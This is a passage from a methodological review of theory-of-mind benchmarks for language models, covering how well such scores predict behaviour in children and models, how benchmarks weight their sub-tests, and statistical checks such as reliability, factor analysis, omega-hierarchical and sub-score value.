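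Imuta, Henry and colleagues (2016), in *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood*, pooled 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12. The correlation between theory-of-mind scores and helping, cooperating and comforting was also .19, and it was about the same for tests of thoughts as for tests of emotions. If the two kinds of test measure partly different abilities, adding their scores together should predict behaviour better than either alone, but separate correlations can't show whether it does.

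These correlations don't establish that theory of mind predicts anything beyond what general ability predicts. *Does Preschool Executive Function Predict Social, Health and Behavioral Outcomes?*, another meta-analysis, found correlations of .10 to .28 between preschoolers' executive function and social outcomes that included prosocial behaviour and acceptance by other children. The .19 for theory of mind is in the middle of that range. Devine and Hughes's *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood* pooled 102 studies and found a moderate association between the two abilities. If executive function correlated at .20 with popularity and .40 with theory of mind, the .19 would shrink to about .12 among children with equal executive function.

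Devine and colleagues' preregistered study of automated scoring provides better evidence. They trained a program on marked answers to the Strange Stories and the Silent Film task from their first sample, then used it to mark the second sample's answers. Teachers who had not seen the answers rated the social skills of 773 children in the second sample, such as leadership, sociable play and "reading between the lines", compared with others of the same age.

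Devine and colleagues controlled for age, vocabulary, gender, special educational needs and eligibility for free school meals, and found that the theory-of-mind factor had an association of .28 with these ratings when people marked the answers (95% interval .15 to .41) and .30 when the program did. They did not control for executive function or non-verbal reasoning, so part of the association may still come from general ability.

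The figures are also for the factor, not the plain total of the marks. In the first sample, the plain total correlated with the factor at about .75, so its correlation with the ratings would probably be lower, perhaps .2. Devine and colleagues advise researchers to use factor scores partly for this reason, but AI benchmarks usually report plain averages. Devine and colleagues also cite evidence that multiple-choice versions of such tasks, the format of many AI benchmarks, are less closely associated with social outcomes than versions that require an explanation.

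### Theory of mind and general cognition in psychosis

Psychosis researchers have compared theory of mind with general cognition (memory, attention and similar abilities) more directly. *Improving Social Cognition in People with Schizophrenia with RC2S* describes a meta-analysis where social cognition was more closely related than general cognition to how well people with schizophrenia managed in the community. It also cites research where social cognition was more closely related to quality of life in patients, but general cognition was more closely related to it in their relatives and in healthy people. Who takes the test can therefore affect whether a theory-of-mind score is a useful predictor, just as it can affect which factors emerge.

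Results are mixed for people who have recently had a first episode of psychosis. The review *Cognition and social functioning in first episode psychosis* describes one study in which adding theory of mind to general cognition improved the prediction of independent living skills and family functioning. In a second, theory of mind was still associated with social functioning after researchers controlled for general cognition, but they followed patients only briefly. In a third, researchers expected general cognition to affect social functioning through theory of mind, but found only a trend in that direction.

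### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer and colleagues used repeated games to test whether AI models that predict a partner's behaviour well (literal theory of mind) also adapt well to that partner (what they call *functional* theory of mind). They measured functional theory of mind by regret, the payoff the best strategy against that partner would have earned minus the payoff the model earned.

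Their simplest game was rock-paper-scissors against a partner that made the same move 100 times in a row. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. LLaMA-2 70B, an old model, predicted the partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret (how far it fell short of the best possible score) was 0.97 points per round, compared with 1 for a player choosing at random. In early experiments, common open models had played rock, paper and scissors about equally often, which is safe against an unknown opponent but a poor strategy against one that always plays rock.

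Riemer and colleagues also calculated the regret the models would have had if they had acted rationally on their own predictions. Besides rock-paper-scissors, they used the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players gain by coordinating but prefer different options, and the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player is tempted to betray the other although both do better if they cooperate. Some partners repeated one move and others responded to the model's moves. The payoffs differ between games, so the regrets in the table can be compared only within a game.

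| Model | Game and partner | Correct predictions | Regret if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | Rock-paper-scissors, fixed move | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Rock-paper-scissors, fixed move | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | Rock-paper-scissors, fixed move | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | Rock-paper-scissors, responsive | 38.6% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
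| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | Battle of the Sexes, responsive | 94.5% | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | Prisoner's Dilemma, responsive | 88.9% | 0.95 | 4.79 |

LLaMA-2 and Mixtral predicted well but played badly. The DeepSeek model, which reasons before answering, did the reverse against the fixed rock-paper-scissors partner. In games with a responsive partner, it played very well in one and very badly in another. An average of its functional scores would therefore be as hard to interpret as an average of theory-of-mind sub-tests.

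Among the six LLaMA-2 models, those that predicted the partner better had higher regret, with a correlation of .95 calculated from the published averages. This seems to reflect instruction tuning, since the chat versions predicted slightly worse and played slightly better. Six related models with accuracies between 92% and 97% are not enough to establish a general law, particularly as the margins of error on regret are often as large as the differences.

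 Even with such a narrow range of scores, though, the result gives no support to using prediction accuracy as a guide to play.

The newer LLaMA-3 70B played poorly even when Riemer and colleagues told it what its partner was about to do. Its regret in rock-paper-scissors was still .24 per round, compared with .08 for a simple learning program that started with no knowledge of the payoffs or the partner. The model seems to have struggled partly because it had to reason over a long record of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, when the model was given its partner's move and told to maximise reward, removing the payoff table from the prompt cut its regret from .77 to .24. A model could therefore have high regret in these games for reasons unrelated to understanding its partner.

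*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the mismatch a "knowing-doing gap". It resembles the gap between explicit and applied questions in SimpleToM, but here the model's own payoff depends on its choice. Reasoning models did significantly worse than older models in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, an interactive test that builds variants of two classic experiments into a board game.

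Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind is enough for some uses, such as giving a person insights to act on. A benchmark's makers should therefore decide which use they have in mind before choosing what to predict.

### Whether higher benchmark scores improve conversations

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested four ways to improve a model's theory of mind. Two were prompts, one telling the model to anticipate the user's needs and the other telling it to take the user's perspective. The other two were kinds of extra training, one of which was reinforcement learning. The team applied all four to Llama-3.1-8B and all but reinforcement learning to GPT-4o. Most of the gains on story benchmarks were small. For example, GPT-4o's score on a first-person version of HiToM rose from 49% to between 51% and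 52%.

None of the methods significantly improved performance on tasks with a definite goal, such as answering exam questions with a simulated user, writing code or editing documents. Training on theory-of-mind stories lowered Llama's accuracy on physics questions by 6.6 points. The results were better in counselling and emotional support, where the two prompts raised GPT-4o's overall rating for mental health conversations from 7.37 to 7.58, with significant gains in listening and empathy.

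Llama's benchmark scores and counselling ratings sometimes moved in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a first-person version of ToMi, a false-belief benchmark, from 61% to 81%, but significantly lowered its ratings for ethical conduct in both sets of counselling conversations. Llama received its best overall counselling ratings with the perspective-taking prompt, which slightly lowered its ToMi score, to 58%.

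The researchers also asked 100 people to hold three-round conversations and rank the replies of different versions without knowing which was which. They showed almost no agreement about which version was best, and the differences between versions were not significant for either model.

This study tests whether particular ways of raising a model's theory-of-mind score also improve its conversations. It doesn't directly test whether a model with a higher score is a better partner than one with a lower score. Extra training might teach a model little more than the format of the stories, and the gains on HiToM were probably too small to produce an improvement that users would notice. *Beyond Words* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from different training data, which linked users' beliefs to the state of the task they were working on. A model trained on these data became better at both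 reasoning about users' mental states and doing the tasks.

### Human tests of sexism, racism and morality

A set of tests can show the expected correlations across AI models and still fail to predict what the models do. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in related tasks. For sexism, they counted gender-stereotyped words in reference letters the models wrote for men and women. For racism, they checked whether the models recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users. For morality, they examined the models' advice on everyday dilemmas.

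The questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. Sexism and racism scores, for example, correlated at .47. But the questionnaire scores had only weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour. Models that scored as less prejudiced on the sexism and racism questionnaires tended to behave in a more biased way. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote letters that praised women for their warmth and generosity.

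Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. That explanation applies less well to theory-of-mind tests, which have right answers and seldom touch on sensitive subjects. The study also covered only 17 models. The 95% interval around the correlation of .47 between the questionnaires runs from about −.01 to .78, so even their agreement is uncertain. The study gives reason for caution about using human tests on models, but it is weaker evidence about theory-of-mind tests specifically.

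### Comparing a total with its sub-tests

None of the human or AI studies discussed here tests whether a total theory-of-mind score predicts an outcome better than its sub-test scores do. The large literature on children may include such a comparison. Gong and colleagues chose to study general improvements and left the separate components to later research. Jung and colleagues used only composite scores, partly because it is unclear what a proper sample of language models would be.

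Testing whether a total score predicts behaviour better than its best sub-test would require a large panel of models. Suppose the total correlates at .50 with an outcome, the best sub-test correlates at .40 with that outcome, and the two scores correlate at .70 with each other. Researchers would need about 360 unrelated models to have an 80% chance of detecting the total's advantage. They would also have to choose the best sub-test in one set of models and compare it with the total in another, because the highest correlation in any one sample is usually partly due to chance.

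It would be much easier to start with children. Devine and colleagues' second sample already includes two theory-of-mind tasks, a vocabulary test and teachers' ratings for more than 700 children. These data are enough to check whether the two tasks together predict social competence better than either does alone.

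## How benchmarks combine their sub-tests, and how a total can be checked

Most theory-of-mind benchmarks combine their sub-test scores into an average. They calculate it in different ways, and the choice of method can change which model ranks first.

### How four benchmarks calculate their totals

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote eight sub-tests for *ToMBench*, including false belief, hints, Strange Stories and faux pas, and gave them to ten models that are now out of date. The overall score is the plain average of the eight sub-test scores. The false-belief sub-test has 600 questions and the persuasion sub-test has 100, so one persuasion question counts as much as six false-belief questions.

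Chen and colleagues also added 390 questions, sorted the whole set into six categories of mental state and averaged the category scores, which changed the model that came first. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had the highest average across sub-tests (75.3%), while the June 2023 version, when it reasoned step by step, had the highest average across categories (also 75.3%).

An average also lets high scores make up for low ones. Some questions tested for the understanding that nobody can imitate something they have never heard of. The two versions of GPT-4 scored 26.7% and 3.3% on these in English, compared with 93.3% for people. Chen and colleagues argue that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task lacks the general ability. If they are right, a model's lowest sub-test score would summarize its ability better than its average.

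*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 8,513 questions in 46 sub-tests, grouped into eight categories. It reports an overall average, but its main text doesn't explain whether that average gives equal weight to each question, each sub-test or each category. The difference matters for perception (working out what someone else can see), where the models' median accuracy was only about 20%. Perception is one category with 500 questions in two sub-tests, so its weight could be 6% by question, 4% by sub-test or 12.5% by category. A model that scored 20% on perception and 85% on everything else would have a total of 81%, 82% or 77%, respectively.

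*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents illustrated stories in several parts, with questions along the way. A model gets credit for a story only if it answers every question correctly. When ToMBench applied a similarly strict rule, the gap between people and the best model grew from 10 to 16 points.

CoMMET has 399 stories that a model can follow from the text alone. The total for these is the percentage the model gets fully right, so belief, with 105 stories, counts five times as much as emotion, with 21. With the pictures included, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 92.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 88.0%. If the nine categories counted equally, the scores would be 88.7% and 88.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Claude's whole lead comes from the category that covers moral judgement, where it got 19 more stories right than GPT-5.4, compared with 18 more overall.

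Kosinski's early false-belief tasks used a similar all-or-nothing rule. A model got credit for a scenario only if it answered both the false-belief and the control questions correctly (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026, *Theory Trace Card*).

| Benchmark | Sub-tests | What counts equally | Headline total | Checks on consistency | Factor analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosinski's tasks | 2 | Scenarios | Yes | True-belief and reversed stories | Impossible with two sub-tests |
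| ToMBench | 8 | Sub-tests | Yes | Five option orders for most models; agreement among question writers | None in the main text |
| CogToM | 46 | Not stated | Yes, with profiles | Five option orders; agreement between annotators | None in the main text |
| CoMMET | 18 | Stories | Yes, separately for stories that need pictures | Review by three people; AI judge compared with people | None in the main text |

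The main texts of the three larger benchmarks also give no reliability coefficient for the total. Their panels of models were too small for a useful factor analysis anyway. An observed correlation of .70 between two sub-tests would have a 95% confidence interval from −.11 to .95 with CoMMET's seven models, and from .39 to .87 with CogToM's 22.

### An example of weights deciding the winner

Suppose the invented Models A and B take a different benchmark, with three sub-tests of 100 questions each.

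| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | 90 | 70 |
| Second-order belief | 90 | 70 |
| Faux pas | 40 | 75 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **73.3** | **71.7** |
| **Average with faux pas counted twice** | **65.0** | **72.5** |

Model A leads as long as the faux pas sub-test makes up less than about 36% of the total weight. Equal weights give that sub-test 33%, so a small increase would reverse the ranking. Model A's lead of 1.7 points is also half its standard error of about 3.4 points.

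Weighting the three sub-tests equally makes belief two thirds of the total, because two of them test belief. If the makers first averaged the two belief sub-tests into one score and then averaged that with the faux pas score, faux pas would count twice as much as each belief sub-test, and Model B would rank first.

A sub-test's stated weight can also differ from its actual influence on the ranking. If every model scores between 95 and 98 on one sub-test and between 30 and 90 on another, the second will decide almost the whole ranking even though both count equally. This probably happens in CogToM. Tong and colleagues found that accuracy was mostly between 90% and 100% on the kinds of task that earlier benchmarks used, but varied much more on the new kinds they added.

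### Reviews of benchmark practice

*Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation* (Soubki and Rambow, 2025) surveyed 16 studies that tested theory of mind in language models. Eight of the datasets covered more than one aspect of theory of mind, and Soubki and Rambow averaged the scores for those to compare all 16 in one table. However, these averages describe different mixtures of abilities.

Their main concern is that models may exploit patterns in the questions that people wouldn't notice. Fewer than half of the studies checked for this, and none of the studies that found better-than-human performance did. Soubki and Rambow then trained three small, old language models on four of the benchmarks. The models averaged at least 96% on every type of question in SimpleToM and over 90% on BigToM, another set of short stories, but only 49% to 66% on the other two benchmarks.

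SimpleToM's awareness questions all have the same answer, so a trained model could get them right without reading the story. A shortcut that works on several sub-tests would make their scores rise together, which would look like evidence of a common ability. However, training a model on a benchmark shows only that a usable pattern exists. Leading models without this training did badly on SimpleToM's behaviour questions, so they evidently weren't using the pattern there.

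*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds from leading conferences up to 2024. In 61% of them, the makers defined what they were measuring as a combination of several abilities. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

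Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each component separately, but they accept that combining several measures of the same concept can help when no single measure is adequate. That is a good reason to report a total if the measures share a concept, which a benchmark's makers can check with the steps below.

### Stating the purpose and the expected structure

The makers should first write down what the total means and which decisions it should inform. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues propose a short form for this, the Theory Trace Card. It has four parts:

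- the theory behind the benchmark and the components of the ability according to that theory
- the components that the benchmark tests
- the task and the scoring rule, including any method of combining scores
- the conclusions that a score supports, and their limits

Their card for Kosinski's tasks lists reasoning about beliefs and about emotions as components, and records that the tasks cover only beliefs. Readers of the card can therefore see that a high score is not evidence of tact.

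The card doesn't require evidence that the components belong together, so a team could fill it in accurately for an average of unrelated sub-tests. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues acknowledge that stating an assumption doesn't make it correct. It would help to add a line to the card on whether the total is a reflective score or a formative index, and which results would count against that interpretation.

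Before seeing any results, a benchmark's makers should also specify which sub-tests they expect to correlate. They might plan three sub-tests each on belief, emotion and visual perspective. Each group should include several answer formats, because otherwise a factor could reflect a shared answer format instead of the ability.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that this is a serious risk. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety, none of which they classed as theory of mind. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they examined whether two benchmarks correlated more strongly when they tested the same concept or used the same format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a key, and free answers marked by an AI judge. A shared format predicted a higher correlation about twice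 as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of .28 and .14). When they grouped formats only by whether an AI judge was used, a shared concept no longer predicted a higher correlation.

### Estimating reliability

Each model should take every sub-test several times, with the questions worded differently each time. *ToMChallenges* (Ma, Gao and Xu, 2023) uses 30 versions each of the Sally-Anne and Smarties tasks and six question formats, from multiple choice to completing a paragraph. The three OpenAI models tested, all now old, performed inconsistently across formats and tasks.

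To estimate a sub-test's reliability, researchers can divide the questions and their rewordings into two random halves, score every model on both halves and correlate the two sets of scores. If the halves correlate at *r*, then

reliability of the whole sub-test = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

A correlation of .67 between the halves of a test gives the full test a reliability of .80. Repeating identical prompts isn't enough to measure reliability, because a model that always gives its most probable answer will nearly always repeat itself.

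A reliable sub-test can still contain faulty questions. In the Smarties example from Ma and colleagues, Juanita sees a closed bag labelled "plate" that contains a vest. The question is what she would expect to find in it "after Juanita opened the bag", and the keyed answer is a plate. A careful reader might object that by then she has seen the vest. All 30 versions use the same template with different names, places and objects, so repeating the task would reproduce the ambiguity.

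Another useful check is how often people agree on the answers. Two annotators chose the same answer for only 72% of the questions about second-order false beliefs before Tong and colleagues revised or discarded the problematic ones.

### Testing many models and removing general capability

The next step is to test as many models as possible, from many developers and with a wide range of ability. Haznitrama and colleagues say a valid factor analysis requires more than 100 models. Desai and colleagues had only 53, but drew them from 31 families and calculated uncertainty by resampling whole families. They also analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately and reached similar conclusions. A theory-of-mind total should also hold up when older and newer models are analysed separately.

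Researchers should also test the models on general benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and programming, so that they can calculate partial correlations between the theory-of-mind sub-tests, controlling for general performance. Desai and colleagues similarly suggest removing the first principal component of all their benchmarks from each score. For a theory-of-mind battery, researchers should calculate that component from the general benchmarks alone, because removing a component calculated from the theory-of-mind sub-tests would remove whatever those sub-tests have in common, including any theory-of-mind factor.

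A simpler way to find sub-tests that are in the wrong group is to compare how strongly each one correlates with tests inside and outside that group. BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, but its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by .15 on average (95% interval .07 to .23). Many BBQ questions have "not answerable" as the right answer, so a model can fail them through poor reasoning as well as through bias. Similarly, a faux pas sub-test that correlated more with reading comprehension than with the rest of its battery might be in the wrong group.

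### Counting the factors

Parallel analysis can then show how many factors to keep. The usual rule is to keep a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile for random data of the same size. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of benchmarks for economically useful work, kept one factor this way. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the threshold of 1.79, and the second was .91, below its threshold of 1.57. The second factor in Montgomery and colleagues' student battery had an eigenvalue of 1.03, so it would probably have failed this test.

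The number of factors isn't always clear. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight measures whose average correlation was only .10. One version of parallel analysis kept two factors and another kept three, while a separate measure of fit was unsatisfactory for every number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) kept five factors in a larger set of benchmark scores. Researchers should therefore use more than one criterion and report any disagreement. They should also run the analysis before and after removing general capability.

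### The bifactor model and omega-hierarchical

Several factors can still have something in common. A bifactor model tests this by letting each sub-test depend on a general factor and on a factor for its own group:

score = (general loading × general factor) + (group loading × group factor) + specific part + error

In a theory-of-mind battery, the general factor would affect all the sub-tests, while a belief factor would affect only the belief sub-tests. *AI Cartography* (2026), which applies such models to AI benchmarks, warns that a more complex model may fit noisy data better without being a more accurate description. A good fit alone therefore doesn't justify a total score.

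A more useful figure is omega-hierarchical, the share of the variance in the total that comes from the general factor:

omega-hierarchical = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the total

The difference from alpha can be large. The first two rows of the table use the earlier invented battery of belief and emotion tests. In the third row, the two groups are more closely related.

| Sub-tests | Correlation within groups | Correlation between groups | Alpha | Omega-hierarchical |
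|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 belief, 3 emotion | .60 | .05 | .69 | .13 |
| 6 belief, 6 emotion | .60 | .05 | .84 | .14 |
| 3 belief, 3 emotion | .60 | .40 | .85 | .71 |

The last two batteries have almost the same alpha, but the general factor accounts for 14% of the variance in one total and 71% in the other. These figures are calculated with all the general loadings set equal. A real analysis should have at least three groups of sub-tests, preferably with three or more in each, so that researchers can estimate the loadings separately.

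Omega-hierarchical has no natural cut-off. At .50, half of the variance in the total comes from something other than the general factor, so a minimum of about .70 seems reasonable if the benchmark's makers set it in advance. They should also recalculate omega-hierarchical after removing general capability. In the earlier example of four sub-tests that correlate at .70 with one another and .80 with general capability, this lowers it from .90 to .44.

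### When a sub-score adds information

A profile also needs evidence, because a sub-score may be too noisy to add information beyond the total. Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, developed a way to check this for educational tests. As Haberman and Sinharay (2011) describe it in *How Does the Knowledge of Subgroup Membership of Examinees Affect the Prediction*, the method compares whether the sub-score or the total better predicts the true sub-score, meaning the sub-score without measurement error.

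The rule, as Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, states it, is that a sub-score adds value if its reliability is higher than the total's "proportional reduction in mean squared error". This is the fraction of the uncertainty about the true sub-score that disappears once we know the total. Suppose there are *k* sub-tests with equal variances, each has reliability *p*, every pair correlates at *r*, and the errors are unrelated. Then

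reduction from knowing the total = (*p* + (*k* − 1)*r*)² / (*pk*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

The table applies the rule to a benchmark with four sub-tests.

| Reliability of each sub-test | Correlation between each pair | Reduction from knowing the total | Does the sub-score add value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| .80 | .10 | .29 | Yes |
| .80 | .70 | .85 | No |
| .44 | .30 | .54 | No |

In the third row, the sub-tests correlate weakly, yet the total still predicts each true sub-score better than the observed sub-score does. The earlier example gave a reliability of .44 for 50 questions and a panel of similar models. Benchmark makers who want a profile of sub-scores in that situation need more questions.

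*Module 32 Subscores I A Statistical Overview* (2025) reports that several educational tests publish sub-scores of inadequate quality, so publishing a profile of sub-scores isn't necessarily the cautious choice. *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (Feinberg and Wainer, 2014) offers a shorter calculation for judging a sub-score's value.

Haberman's rule depends on how sub-scores and totals have been related in the panel so far. A developer can change that relationship by training a model for one sub-test, so a sub-score that added nothing beyond the total last year may become informative.

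### Which results support which score

| Result | What the makers can report |
|---|---|
| One general factor accounts for most of the total's variance, even after removing general capability | A total, as an estimate of what the sub-tests share |
| The general factor is strong at first but weak after removing general capability | A total, with a statement that it mostly reflects general capability |
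| The general factor is weak, but the weights suit a stated use and the total predicts the relevant outcome | A formative index |
| The general factor is weak, the sub-scores are reliable and add value, and no use justifies particular weights | A profile only |
| The sub-scores are unreliable | Preliminary results, until the makers add questions |

The Apgar score, which Desai and colleagues mention, is an example of a formative index. Doctors judge a newborn's condition by adding up scores for five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone. The signs don't have to correlate, because the purpose is to find babies who need help.

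### The case for a headline number

A single number makes models easier to compare, since few readers can weigh up 46 sub-scores for each of 22 models. If a benchmark's makers don't publish a total, others may calculate their own, as Soubki and Rambow did for their survey.

A total score also helps researchers follow progress. In CogToM, early models such as Llama 2 scored between 45% and 55% overall, while the leading models of late 2025 scored above 80%. Such comparisons mean little unless the sub-tests and weights stay fixed.

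A fixed total also makes it harder for developers to report only favorable results. If two equally good models take 46 sub-tests, each will score higher on about half of them by chance, and both developers could publish an impressive list of wins.

However, a total can hide important changes. When Saxena and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B a solved example, its total rose while its judgement score fell to 14%. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues add that leaderboards encourage developers to improve whichever parts of an ability are easiest to test, and those parts may matter little in real use.

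On balance, a total score is worth keeping if the benchmark's makers call it an index and publish the weights and sub-test scores beside it. They should also give its margin of error and show how the ranking changes under other reasonable weights. In the example of Models A and B, readers would then see that neither has a secure lead.

### What a small team can do

Few teams can test 100 models, and many available models are close relatives. A small team can start with the data Desai and colleagues have released, which include the answers and scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The team would give its own sub-tests to some of the same models and compare the results with the published scores. Those scores would provide a measure of general capability with little extra work.

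Desai and colleagues also compared pairs of benchmarks using individual answers. For each pair, they hid 20% of the results and predicted them in two ways, first estimating one ability for each model and then a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured accuracy as the chance that a correct answer received a higher predicted probability than an incorrect one. For reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, separate abilities improved accuracy by only .011, so one ability worked almost as well. For benchmarks of refusing harmful requests and of wrongly refusing harmless ones, the improvement was .062. A team could make the same comparison between its belief and emotion sub-tests.

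This method gets more information out of each model, but it can't replace testing more models. Desai and colleagues calculated the margins of error for these figures by resampling questions, so they don't show how much the results might change with different models. The method also assumes that each benchmark measures one ability. General capability could explain why a single ability predicts both sets of answers.

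A team with only seven or ten models should publish a profile of sub-scores, or an index with a stated purpose, and avoid claiming that the total measures one underlying ability. It can still estimate each sub-score's margin of error, reword the questions, and test how much the ranking depends on the weights. If it also publishes every model's answer to every question, other teams can add models later and run the factor analysis that was impossible with so few.
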